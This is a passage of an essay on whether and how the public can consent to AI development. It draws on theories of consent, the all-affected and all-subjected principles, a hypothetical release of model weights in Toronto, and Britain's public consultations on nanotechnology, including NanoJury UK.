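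Ordinary people can therefore get a binding say on at least one thing connected with AI, but these votes only decide whether data centers can be built locally. Voters said they worried about water, electricity, noise and land, and someone can object to a data center's noise and still like the chatbot it runs. Lovely writes that no one would vote for artificial general intelligence. He may be right, but a vote against a data center doesn't show it. A local ban also doesn't protect residents from the models, because if the company builds in the next county, the same AI will reach Monterey Park through the internet.

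A national referendum could ask the whole public for consent, but the question would need careful wording. "Should the law let companies develop advanced AI?" is too broad, because it covers everything from better weather forecasts to the replacement of most office workers. A more accurate question would say that the technology's makers cannot predict what it will do, set limits on it, and ask for permission for perhaps three years, after which voters would decide again. Voters would then be somewhat like volunteers in a drug's first human trial, who accept uncertain risks on stated terms and can withdraw.

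Even then, most voters might know very little about the matter. In *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, Matt Zwolinski finds it puzzling that a patient's consent counts only if she understands her options, while a voter's ballot counts even if he doesn't know who the other candidate is. The voter's choice authorises force against other people, whereas the patient's mainly concerns her own body, so one might expect the stricter rule to apply to the voter.

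One could reply that voting and consenting serve different purposes. A ballot is a fair way for equals to settle a disagreement, and a state that tested voters' knowledge first would have to trust somebody to set the test. But that is a defense of the vote as a procedure, not as informed consent. The 1,362 people on the losing side in Monterey Park did not agree to the ban, and at most they have good reason to accept it.

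Another defence of voting relies on the size of the electorate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Condorcet jury theorem as central to the case against Plato, who wanted to leave government to those able to govern. According to the theorem, if each voter is independently more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. For example, if 10,001 such voters each have a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time.

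Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority votes when voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. But if 10,000 voters each have a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. When nobody can list a technology's effects, there is little reason to think that the average voter or the average expert is more likely than not to be right. Voters also read the same headlines, so they do not judge independently. The theorem therefore gives some support to a public vote on familiar matters, such as whether a town wants more traffic, but very little to a vote on what superintelligent systems will do. A better reason to let the public decide is that the public bears the risk.

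### Consent inferred from behaviour

People often agree to things without saying so. Someone who gets into a taxi and gives an address has agreed to pay the fare. Implied consent, Wong's second model, extends this to public decisions. On this view, people who have accepted one technology have indirectly accepted others with similar risks. Other versions infer people's acceptance of risk from what they buy.

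This model is attractive because it relies on what people do, which may be a better guide than what they tell a pollster. Wong has several objections. Judging two technologies equally risky requires an objective measure of risk, but under deep uncertainty there are no agreed probabilities to base one on. Inferring consent from purchases also assumes that people apply the same values in a shop as in public life, and that those values don't change over time. And whoever infers consent ends up deciding for everyone else, because an expert who can work out what the public has accepted has no reason to ask.

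AI companies and their supporters can make a stronger argument than the one Wong criticises, because people are using the technology in question. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. On this view, their choices show consent better than any referendum could, since users make them again every day and know the product first-hand.

That argument does show that people find these products useful, and any fair account of what the public wants has to include that. An adult who asks a chatbot to plan her meals, knowing that it makes mistakes, has consented to the risk of bad meals. The question is how much further her consent extends.

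Even a user's agreement to the terms is doubtful, because so few users read them. Anil Dash (2025) argues in *The Internet of Consent* that the concept of consent doesn't exist on the modern internet. Some users are also under pressure to use AI. A freelance translator may dislike it and use it anyway, because rivals who use it charge half as much. It would be odd to count her subscription as approval of how the market has narrowed her choices.

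Even a user who has read every word of the terms and is under no pressure has agreed only to use this product. She hasn't agreed to the next model, which may be able to do things this one cannot, or to her provider's plan to build a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Her payments help to fund that plan, but people contribute to many things they don't endorse, including, through their taxes, wars they voted against.

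More importantly, she can consent only for herself. Dash complains that someone trained an AI model on his website without asking him, and he would have that complaint even if he had never opened a chatbot. People who live near a data centre hear its fans even if they don't own a computer. When an insurance company replaces its call centre with AI, the managers have agreed to the change and the customers may like it, but neither group can agree on behalf of the people who answered the phones. Even if 90 percent of a country used AI every day and enjoyed it, it would not follow that the other 10 percent accepted what it did to them.

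A user who closes her account protects herself from bad advice and stops the company from collecting her new conversations. She could still lose her job because of AI, or have her bank attacked by someone else using the same model. Neither users nor non-users can withdraw from effects like these.

### What reasonable people would accept

Paramedics treat an unconscious man without waiting for permission because he would almost certainly give it if he could. Hypothetical consent, the third of Wong's models, applies similar reasoning to institutions and policies, so that a decision is legitimate if people would agree to it under suitable conditions. In the ideal version, which draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, fully rational people choose in an ideal world. Other versions assume more realistic conditions, including unequal power and scarce resources.

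Unlike the other two models, this one can cover people nobody can ask, such as future generations. It also somewhat limits what decision-makers can do, because they have to justify the decision to the people who would fare worst under it, and the decision-makers' own profit would not justify it to them.

Wong cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who questioned whether an agreement that never took place could justify anything. A defender of hypothetical consent can reply that the justification comes from the fairness of the imaginary procedure. But Wong observes that one could then appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out.

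The theorist's assumptions about the imaginary people can also settle the answer in advance. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 10 percent chance of halving it. The expected income is 1.85 times the present one, so someone who goes by expected income will accept the technology. Someone who judges each option by its worst outcome will refuse, because accepting could halve their income and refusing would leave it unchanged. Neither is irrational. The problem is worse with AI, because there are no agreed probabilities to use in place of the 90 and 10 percent.

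Reasonable people also hold incompatible views of what a good life is. Wong thinks this is especially troublesome for geoengineering, which could change the conditions under which human beings flourish. AI could change work in a similar way. Someone who thinks of a job as a burden may welcome a machine that takes it, while someone whose craft is the centre of her life would see this as a loss that no income could make up for. It is hard to say which of them is the reasonable person whose consent counts.

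The model is still useful for rejecting policies. If no sensible person in the worst-affected group would accept a policy, that is a strong reason against it, though passing this test does not amount to permission.

### Decisions by elected bodies

Wong also argues that people who call geoengineering illegitimate because the public can't directly decide on it are assuming one ideal, participatory democracy, in which decisions are legitimate when those subject to them have taken part. Someone who believes in representative democracy may be satisfied if elected representatives decide. Critics of the AI companies who complain that nobody voted on AI therefore need a further argument, because in most countries the public doesn't vote directly on most laws either.

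In 2009 the philosopher David Morrow and the climate scientists Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer recommended informed consent for geoengineering research. By 2013 they had replaced it with political legitimacy, under which a decision is acceptable if legitimate institutions representing everyone affected made it and respected people's moral rights.

Consent through a legislature has major advantages for AI. A legislature can hire experts, hold hearings for months and demand documents that a voter will never see. It can pass a law for today's models and change it when better evidence arrives, which is especially useful when nobody can forecast the effects. It can also strike bargains, such as allowing a technology and taxing it to support those who lose their jobs, whereas a referendum usually offers only yes or no.

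Representatives, however, can authorise something only by making a decision about it. When Amodei gave his *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so companies were largely policing themselves, according to CBS News. A legislature may do nothing because it has chosen to leave companies free, or because it is divided, busy or under pressure from lobbyists, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Treating its inaction as permission is therefore the same mistake as treating a user's silence as consent.

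Elections don't supply the missing decision either. As Zwolinski notes, voters rarely get to decide on a single policy. They choose between candidates with bundles of positions, so a candidate who wins on taxes may have no mandate on AI.

Elected officials can also contradict each other. In 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause data centre construction until November 2027, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Maine's constitution determines whose decision stands, and opponents of data centres have good reason to accept that the procedure was lawful. But it would be hard to claim that the people of Maine had consented to data centres, since their legislators had voted for a pause.

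Van de Poel adds the familiar worry that a majority may demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people for the collective good. He therefore doesn't treat approval by an elected body as sufficient and wants those who bear the risk to have their own influence and protection. Morrow and his colleagues address this worry with their clause about moral rights.

### Whether consent is the wrong standard

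Many people would say that new technology doesn't need the public's consent in advance. Bolt wrote in a headline of 30 November 2026 that nobody elected Amodei, and that is OK. Nobody elected the inventors of the printing press, the telegraph or the electric light either. They built the things, people chose whether to buy them, and governments made rules when problems appeared. If the public had voted on the printing press, it might well have sided with the scribes against it.

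Philosophy supports this view better than the appeal to history does. In *Consent in Clinical Research*, Collin O'Neil (2018; not Onora O'Neill) argues that whether medical researchers need consent depends chiefly on whether the study would otherwise infringe the subjects' rights. Most effects of most inventions do not infringe anybody's rights. A supermarket that opens next to a family grocer may put him out of business, but it does not need his permission, because he has an interest in keeping his customers but no right to them. The same seems to be true of a company whose AI draws pictures more cheaply than an illustrator can, provided the company obtained its training material fairly. The illustrator may still deserve help, which the state can give.

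This argument defeats the broad claim that companies need everyone's consent before they change everyone's circumstances. It does not apply to physical danger, because the grocer does have a right not to be killed. Wong notes that several ethicists consider it wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent, unless there is some special justification.

Defenders of law and elections can answer with the example of cars. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and societies handle this with licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance. Few people think each pedestrian should have a veto over driving. If these rules are enough for cars, which kill people every day, there seems to be little reason to require more for AI.

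Opponents answer that the arrangement works for cars because each crash hurts a few people, so an insurer can pay the survivors, and lawmakers can study the wrecks and change the rules. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, however, the harm would be irreversible and reach everyone. Nobody could pay compensation, and what lawmakers learned would come too late to help.

Van de Poel describes a problem, identified by the technology scholar David Collingridge, that makes waiting for evidence risky even with lesser harms. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't yet know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is so entrenched that they can hardly change it. Van de Poel also considers the argument that companies should be free to introduce whatever they like as long as they harm nobody. An experimental technology could always cause unknown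 harm, so no company can promise in advance that its product will be harmless.

Correction after the fact has sometimes worked for general harms too. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, which is now slowly recovering. But the damage was gradual, and manufacturers could find substitutes. For some dangers, governments have acted before a catastrophe. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. Governments made these treaties without asking each citizen for consent, which partly supports the defenders of law and elections.

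The defenders can also reply that delay can do irreversible harm too. Amodei thinks AI could help find cures for most cancers, and a later cure would not help patients who die during a pause. Opponents can answer that voters who regret a pause can end it at the next election, but there may be no next election after a catastrophe. That is a good reason to require a collective decision before anyone takes such a risk, though some patients could still die because of the delay.

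## Who counts as affected

A collective decision needs a group to make it. When Monterey Park voted on data centres, the city limits determined who could take part. No such boundary contains the effects of AI, and people cannot set one by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people is deciding whether to let a factory discharge waste into the river. In the town, 6,000 people are in favour and 4,000 are against. All 5,000 people in a village downstream are against. The factory gets 60 percent of the vote if only the town votes, but 40 percent if the village votes too. The town could hold a ballot on whether to include the village, but the villagers would want to vote in that ballot, and the same dispute would start again.

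Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great writers on democracy had almost entirely neglected it, and F. G. Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot solve it, since any vote requires a group of voters to be chosen first. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks Whelan's criticism is too radical. He follows Gustaf Arrhenius, who replied that a theory of democracy can state an ideal about who should take part. People can then judge any political system by how close it comes to that ideal, however the system arose.

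Without such an ideal, even a flawlessly run vote can be worthless. In Fung and Gray's volume *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024), Anna Stilz imagines that in 1945 the United States annexed the part of Germany it occupied, after a referendum in which Americans and Germans had equal votes and nearly all the votes in favour were American. The Germans would have had no good reason to accept the result. An AI company that asked only its own customers whether to release a product with worldwide effects would have a milder version of the same problem.

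### Everyone a decision might affect

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, which required that what touches all similarly be approved by all. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

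Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle reaches much further than voters in neighbouring countries. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi sets out the argument in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (2016). For example, a government might be choosing whether to build a new airport north or south of a city.

1. It might seem natural to include only the people the decision actually affects, such as those who will live under the flight path. But nobody knows which flight path that is until the decision has been made, and the decision depends on who makes it. The government would have to know the result before it could draw up the list of voters.
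2. So it must include everyone whom any option on the ballot would affect, which means the residents of both sites.
3. Whoever wrote the ballot could have put a third site on it, or a railway, or no building at all. If only the printed options counted, the author of the ballot could exclude people by leaving out the options that concern them. So the government must also include everyone whom an option could affect if it might have been on the ballot.

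The money for an airport could also go to hospitals, the army or foreign aid, so the third step brings in a great many people. Goodin concluded that there are good grounds, at least in principle, for giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepted only one way to narrow this, which is to leave out people whom a decision might affect but probably would not.

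Because worldwide universal voting is hardly practical, he also described two substitutes. The better one is a limited world government that hears appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote. The other is a body of international law that requires states to compensate such people.

Koenig-Archibugi thinks the principle is less demanding than it looks, because earlier decisions limit later ones. An official with a fixed budget for schools in four villages can do little to affect anyone outside them, however she spends it. Only a few people therefore have a claim to a say in her choices, and a researcher can identify them. A wider public has a claim to a say in the earlier decisions that set the budget, created the agency and defined the problem.

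His own fieldwork shows what can go wrong if those earlier decisions leave people out. He interviewed about 60 parents in Indian villages helped by a United Nations agency's project against child labour. International policy aimed to abolish children's work, but the parents' priority was schools where teachers turned up and did not discriminate against poor or low-caste pupils. He notes that giving people a say late in the process does not make up for excluding others from the choices that shaped it.

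Companies make most of the early decisions about AI. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a "political community deficit", in which no democratic body has the authority to set the principles that govern how AI behaves. Companies do ask people how a chatbot should answer them, and the narrower that question is, the fewer people it unfairly leaves out. But the decision to build more powerful systems comes earlier and leaves much more undecided, so Koenig-Archibugi's way of shrinking the public does not work for it.

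### Effects that give nobody a vote

In the best-known objection to the all-affected principle, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

Mark Warren, a political theorist who defends the principle, replies that it should cover only people's essential interests in governing themselves and developing their abilities. He argues that letting others choose a woman's husband would override those interests. Stilz objects that a rejected suitor also has a serious interest in marrying the woman he loves. Giving him a smaller vote than hers would not solve this, since he should have no vote at all.

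She extends the point to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its current students and faculty combined. If the applicants had been able to vote on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves. In her view, justice limits what Harvard may do (it may not exclude people because of their race, for example), but within those limits the choice is Harvard's. An AI company could likewise claim that it doesn't need the permission of everyone it affects, just as the supermarket didn't need the grocer's permission to open.

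How well a company can defend its choice as private depends on the danger. Stilz holds that a self-governing people may not make decisions that significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights, and it would be strange to allow a company more freedom than that. So a company cannot show that its choice is private without some idea of the choice's effects. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework for making AI decisions more democratic. It deliberately leaves open which decisions should be democratic, though it lists the replacement of human workers by AI agents as a plausible example.

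A deeper doubt is whether being affected should give someone a right to take part at all. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) argues that three reasons philosophers have offered for such a right all fail: protecting people's interests, self-government and welfare. The first does look weak on its own, since a court can protect a villager's drinking water without giving her a vote, and may do so better than an election in which the town outnumbers the village.

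### Only those the rule binds

The philosopher Nancy Fraser rejected the all-affected principle partly because of the butterfly effect. If everything affects everyone, the principle excludes nobody. She prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives people a say in the rules of the institutions they live under. This fits ordinary democracy well, since residents of Toronto must obey Canadian law and so have a claim to help make it, while people in Lagos mostly do not.

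The rule becomes harder to apply when a state uses force abroad. If being subject to a state means having a legal duty to obey it, foreign villagers it bombs would have no claim, since it gives them no laws to obey. If it means being open to coercion, the villagers count, but so does everyone else the state has the power to coerce, which for a powerful state is a very large group. Goodin points out that states also claim the right to prosecute foreigners anywhere who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism against them, so even this narrower principle would give many people abroad a vote on at least those laws.

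Someone who accepts these corrections still has to explain why commands matter so much more than other kinds of power. A translator in Lisbon whose clients switch to an American company's model has received no order from the company or the US government. Warren therefore thinks the all-subjected principle gains neatness but loses relevance. Its defenders can reply that the translator can vote for a Portuguese government that taxes, restricts or compensates. That reply is good if Portugal can do something about the harm, but poor if the harm is a worldwide failure of security.

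### Votes in proportion to the stake

Another way to limit Goodin's conclusion is to include many people but give more influence to those with more at stake. Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference between the possible outcomes for them. Suppose a new road would slightly benefit 1,000 people, each with a stake of 1, and destroy the homes of ten others, each with a stake of 200. The road wins by 1,000 to 10 if everyone has an equal vote, but loses by 2,000 to 1,000 if votes are proportional to stakes. This partly answers van de Poel's worry about majorities that sacrifice a few people for the collective good.

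It is hard to find someone to measure the stakes. Goodin warns that if officials ask people how much they have to lose, people will exaggerate to get more votes. He describes a fairer scheme in which everyone receives the same number of points each year and uses more of them on the issues they care about most. But he prefers giving each person one vote for representatives who decide a wide range of matters, because someone with little at stake in one will probably have more at stake in another.

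Warren finds the reasoning for weighted votes compelling but thinks the public would see them as a ranking of citizens, since people treat an equal vote as a sign of equal worth. He would keep votes equal and find other ways to give the most affected people more influence, just as schools have associations for parents and teachers but not for other taxpayers.

### A say through one's own state

Most people's governments already represent them in some way in international affairs. On this view, Canadians decide what companies in Canada may do, Nigerians decide what happens in Nigeria, and the two governments negotiate about anything that crosses the border.

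Goodin thinks this arrangement made sense when neighbours affected one another more than anyone else did. Territory was only ever a rough sign of who dealt with whom and how much, and he thinks it has become a poor one. He proposes another tier of government above the state for matters that cross borders, leaving local questions to local voters.

Stilz defends separate self-governing peoples, but not a right to harm others. She argues that people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a common enterprise and its ways of making decisions, and that a vote among strangers does not create this commitment. A shared vote may also fail to protect the weaker side. If Peruvian factories polluted Bolivia and the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians who cared about their jobs could outvote 10 million Bolivians. She thinks an international regulator that hears the Bolivians'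 case might treat them more fairly without giving them a vote. This would protect them, but she does not describe it as giving them a say, since a benevolent monarch can also listen to his subjects.

A government can also represent its people poorly, because it holds no free elections or has little to bargain with. Laura Valentini, whose argument Fung and Gray summarise, lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen, although the result affected her greatly. She thinks she deserved some influence because she contributed to British society, and that being affected was not enough by itself. By that standard, someone who has never had any dealings with the country where an AI company operates has a weaker claim, even if they have more to lose.

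### When nobody can list the effects

A family that bought a refrigerator in 1935 could not have foreseen damage to the ozone layer, so it could not have counted a child playing outdoors in southern Chile fifty years later among the people affected. If a list of effects is incomplete, the list of people affected will be too, and nobody can tell from the list who is missing.

Goodin's one restriction is to include only people whom a decision would probably affect. Organisers can't apply it under deep uncertainty because they have no agreed probabilities. If they instead include anyone the decision might possibly affect, they end up including everyone. If they rely on one expert's forecast, that expert in effect decides who can vote.

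Weighted voting also has problems. Tännsjö's measure of a person's stake is the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, regardless of how likely either is. If advanced AI could kill everyone, then almost everyone's stake is their whole life, and the votes are nearly equal. Multiplying each stake by its probability would make the votes differ again, but only if the probabilities were known. If one forecaster gives a translator a 90 percent chance of losing her livelihood and another gives her 10 percent, her vote would be nine times heavier under the first forecast than under the second.

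The all-subjected principle and the state-based rule are easier to apply when effects are uncertain. The Canadian government can identify who lives under its laws without predicting AI's effects. This helps anyone who has to organise a vote next year, but the rules avoid the uncertainty only because they ignore the effects that people complained about.

Some people, such as illustrators, junior lawyers and the neighbours of data centres, already know that AI affects them. A government could begin by including them and add others as it learned more. Tännsjö argues that including only some of the affected people can create a bias in their favour, so if it is impossible to include all of them, it might be better to include none. That seems too strong here, because leaving everyone out would leave the decision to the company, which is not neutral because it has a great deal at stake.

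### A company in one city publishes a model

Suppose a company in Toronto has trained a powerful AI model, and its directors are considering whether to publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If they do, anyone with enough computers could run the model, adapt it and strip out its safeguards, and the directors could not take back the copies. A hospital in Nairobi or a criminal gang could use the model without paying the company.

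People often call publishing a model's weights democratic because it gives everyone access. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes this from the democratisation of governance, which means sharing influence over decisions, and treats the latter as more basic. On that account, a decision to give everyone access is acceptable only if the people it will affect accept it. If a company's board alone decided to publish the weights, no one outside the boardroom would have a say in that decision, even though everyone would get access to the model.

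| Rule | Who decides | People in other countries | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-subjected principle | Canadian voters, through a law on publishing models | No say, unless the law binds them too | No say, though some will later live under the law |
| All-affected principle, counting anyone the release might affect | Everyone on Earth | The same say as Canadians | A claim to a say that nobody can deliver |
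| All-affected principle, counting only those it would probably affect | Whoever appears in the accepted forecast | A say if the forecast includes them | A claim if the forecast includes them, but no way to use it |
| Influence in proportion to the stake | Everyone with a stake, with unequal votes | More or less than Canadians, depending on the estimates | Perhaps the largest combined stake, but no vote |
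| A say through one's own state | The Canadian government | Their governments can protest or bargain | Whatever protection present governments choose to give |

About one in 200 people in the world is Canadian. The all-subjected principle and the state-based rule give Canada a clear procedure it could use now, but they exclude the other 199. The widest version of the all-affected principle includes them, though no institution exists through which they could vote.

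The state-based rule has a further weakness when a decision cannot be undone. Suppose companies in 20 countries could each publish an equally dangerous model, and each government independently has a 90 percent chance of forbidding it. The chance that all 20 forbid it is only about 12 percent. One permission is enough to expose everyone to the risk, even if the other 19 governments reject it, which is the reverse of the town in which every resident has a veto. Governments can solve this only by binding one another by treaty.

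People who have no recognised way to object will look for other ways. Fung and Gray open their volume with *Termination Shock*, a novel by Neal Stephenson in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This improves the climate in some countries and worsens it in others. Texas is indifferent and the federal government does not notice, so other governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers.

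Goodin's substitutes look more useful than a world vote in the Toronto case if they operate early enough. An international body could hear objections from Nigeria or Bolivia before the release and order a delay. After the release, an appeal could not bring the weights back. Compensation would also be difficult, because the victims of an attack might be unable to prove that the attackers had used this model.

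### People who cannot take part

Even an organiser who wanted to ask the whole world would miss many people, including children, who are nearly a third of the world's population and will live with the results longest. An online consultation would also leave out the more than two billion people who do not use the internet, although their jobs and banks are as exposed to AI as anyone's.

Both problems have partial solutions. Parents already decide for children in medicine, and many older teenagers could judge a proposal for themselves. Organisers can choose people by lot, travel to them, pay them and provide interpreters. Tim Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* presents options for bringing people affected by AI into decision-making, including a global citizens' assembly. Such an assembly could include a farmer who has never been online, but he could not consent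 for other offline farmers.

No amount of money or organisation can enable future people to take part in today's decisions. Tännsjö uses this to argue against the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. He argues that the principle requires the impossible, because political decisions affect future people.

Tännsjö avoids the problem by denying that political decisions affect people who will live several generations from now. A large policy changes whom people meet and marry and when they have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit estimated that three centuries after a community chose such a policy, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen differently. Suppose that people in the year 2400 have poorer but still worthwhile lives because a government buried nuclear waste carelessly. If the government had been careful,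 those people would never have existed. The careless policy has not made them worse off, so on Tännsjö's account it has not affected them, and they have no claim to a say. He still thinks the carelessness would be wrong, because it makes the world worse rather than because it wrongs anyone in particular.

On this argument, the more thoroughly a technology such as AI disrupts the world, the sooner it changes who is born, and the fewer future people its makers can be said to affect. A technology that ended the human race would affect no future people. Most people would take that as a sign that something is wrong with this meaning of "affect". Tännsjö mentions a simpler case, in which someone hides a can of poisoned food and plainly harms a stranger who eats it generations later. Published weights could be like the can if they sat unused on a disk until somebody used them in 2150, but a release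 that had already transformed society would be more like the nuclear waste.

Some philosophers want to reserve seats in parliaments for representatives of future generations. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren compared these representatives to the lawyers and trustees who act for the dead or for unborn heirs. Tännsjö replies that future people cannot hold such a representative to account, so this is not political representation in the usual sense. He is right that it would not give future people a vote, but a member of parliament whose only job was to ask how long a risk would last could still do some good by delaying the Toronto release or insisting on conditions. She could not say that people in 2150 had agreed to it.

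### A very small say

Giving everyone a say might settle who belongs to the public, but each person would then have very little influence. If each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, one voter has about a 1 in 135 chance of deciding a vote the size of Monterey Park's, which had 11,683 ballots. With five billion voters, the chance falls to about 1 in 89,000, and if just 51 percent lean towards yes, it is practically zero.

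Stilz compares a global vote to dinner with a large group of friends. A woman who orders her own meal controls what she eats, but she loses that control if the whole table votes on it. Similarly, having a share in a global vote is not like giving personal consent.

Much of this also applies to national elections, where one vote among tens of millions is almost never decisive. Defenders of a global vote can reasonably ask why a Canadian's small share is acceptable and a world citizen's is not. Stilz answers that the size of their share is not what makes people self-governing. She accepts her department's hiring decisions even when her colleagues outvote her, because she values the department and its way of deciding, and she would resent a dean who overruled them in favour of her own candidate. People can feel that way about a country, but she doubts that they yet feel it about the world, because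 they know too little of one another's lives.

Warren replies that voting is only one kind of influence. People can also join unions, sue, protest and organise around a single issue across borders, and they tend to do so when their essential interests are at stake. A translators' association that can delay a release gives each member more power over that release than one vote among five billion would.

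Stilz also leaves open the possibility that equal votes are justified because they recognise people as one another's equals, regardless of how much each voter controls. That reason could apply across borders. A global ballot on the Toronto model would treat the farmer in Bolivia, the company's chief executive and its directors alike, with one vote each. It would not amount to the farmer's informed consent, but if it were binding, the directors could not publish the weights against a majority.

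## Nanotechnology: consulting the public before there were products

By the time the directors in Toronto considered publishing their model, the company had already paid to train it. A vote at that stage could only accept or refuse a finished product. A government that wanted the public to have more influence could consult people before anyone had built the product, but it would have less to tell them.

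David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. The Collingridge dilemma, as it is now known, is that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown. In 1900 a town council could have passed a by-law banning cars from its streets, but no councillor could have known how many people cars would kill. By 1970 anyone could look up the number of deaths, but millions of families lived in suburbs that they could not easily leave without a car.

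This is a particular problem for consent, which requires both information and the freedom to refuse, because the public tends to have these at different times. People can refuse before they know much, but by the time they are well informed, refusing may mean giving up more than most of them would accept.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, name large scale, long lead times and inflexibility as properties that make a technology hard to control. They describe upstream engagement, consulting the public before a technology has products, settled uses or fixed public attitudes, as one response to the dilemma. The hope is that a wide range of people, asked early, will point out the parts of a technology that might later prove hard to control, while its developers can still avoid them. Lay people are not expected to forecast effects that specialists cannot.

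### Why Britain asked early

Two disputes in the 1990s persuaded British officials to consult the public about nanotechnology before there were products. In 1990 the government assured people that beef was safe, despite an epidemic of the cattle disease BSE, and later had to admit that people could catch it. In 1996, imports of genetically modified soya started a bitter argument about farming and food. The government held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, but many who came to its open meetings had already made up their minds.

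Some social scientists thought officials were wrong to assume that people distrusted science because they knew too little about it, and that better explanations would win their trust. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that people might have doubts about the institutions in charge of a technology, which teaching them the science would not remove. The physicist Richard Jones tells this history in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. Jones advised Britain's main funder of nanotechnology research and chaired a group that studied the consultations, so he knew them well but was not a detached observer.

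Nanotechnology looked likely to cause the next dispute. A material's chemical and electrical properties can change when its particles are smaller than about 100 billionths of a metre. This makes the particles useful, but it also means that safety tests on larger pieces may not apply to them. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. The following year the British government asked two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study the technology's benefits and dangers.

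The academies took a year and published 21 recommendations in July 2004. They also consulted the public through a representative survey and two workshops where people could question a scientist. Very few people had heard of nanotechnology. Survey respondents who could define it were fairly positive, whereas workshop participants were enthusiastic about the benefits but also worried about long-term risks and control. So the results depended partly on whether the organisers had given people time to think.

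The academies argued that nanotechnology was still at an early stage because the government and firms had not yet made many of the important investment decisions, nobody knew the social effects, and public attitudes had not hardened. They called for a debate about which directions were desirable and who should benefit from public spending on research. Some products already existed, however. Companies were putting nanoparticles into skin creams and socks, and people in the later consultations were surprised to learn that labels did not have to mention them.

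### What a consultation is for

In a 1990 article on environmental risk, the political scientist Daniel Fiorino gave three reasons for involving lay people in technical decisions. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The substantive reason is that lay people notice problems that experts miss, which improves the decision. The instrumental reason is that people are more likely to trust and accept a decision if the authorities consulted them.

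Only the normative reason requires giving people power. Officials can learn about a problem from someone who has no vote, and they can win trust with a consultation that changes nothing, at least until people find out. The British government accepted the academies' call for dialogue and said that dialogue would be "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". In giving this instrumental reason, the government assumed that nanotechnology should have a future. But its outline programme of August 2005 added other aims, such as helping institutions respond to the public's concerns.

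Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, made a different distinction, based on what a consultation gives policymakers. A consultation "closes down" a question when it ends in a single recommendation that officials can adopt and cite. It "opens up" the question when it sets out several possible choices, the assumptions that favour each, and the remaining disagreements. Opening up is more honest when nobody can list a technology's effects, but ministers can more easily ignore several conditional answers than one clear recommendation.

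Three questions can help to show whether a consultation had any influence:

- Could the participants have said no? If no possible answer would have stopped or delayed anything, their agreement did not authorise it.
- Had a body with power promised to respond? Without such a promise, officials can leave the results on a shelf and break no commitment.
- Did any decision differ from what was already planned?

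An honest consultation can get a "no" to the last question, because people may agree with the plan. A "yes" can mislead too, since officials may have changed their minds for some other reason. The test also measures only influence, and a dozen people could greatly influence a decision without consenting on anyone else's behalf.

### NanoJury UK

The best-known of the British exercises was a citizens' jury that met in Halifax, West Yorkshire, in June and July 2005. Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, a nanotechnology researcher at Cambridge, had the idea, and a research centre at Newcastle University ran it. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), a review of six British projects, describes the design. Sixteen local people served. The organisers wanted people whom policymakers rarely hear from, so they wrote to people on the electoral register and asked youth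 and community workers to suggest others. The cash cost was £45,000 up to June 2005.

The jurors chose young people, exclusion and crime as their first topic and spent eight evenings on it. They then spent ten sessions of two and a half hours on nanotechnology, which the organisers had chosen. To keep the process fair, a panel drawn from several interest groups selected the six witnesses who gave evidence.

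The jurors unanimously recommended that manufacturers label all manufactured nanoparticles in plain English and that each one be tested for safety as if it were a new substance. They all agreed that public money should go to technologies that help with long-term problems such as health and the environment, and that the government should be more open about where it was spending that money. They also wanted a committee that included members of the public to decide at which stages of research further juries should meet. The jury recorded how much support each proposal had and published 14 minority recommendations alongside the unanimous ones, so in Stirling's terms it opened up the question more than most juries do.

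Three jurors presented the results to officials, scientists and journalists in London in September 2005. A government group that coordinated nanotechnology policy promised a formal response, but it had still not given one when Gavelin and her colleagues published their review nearly two years later.

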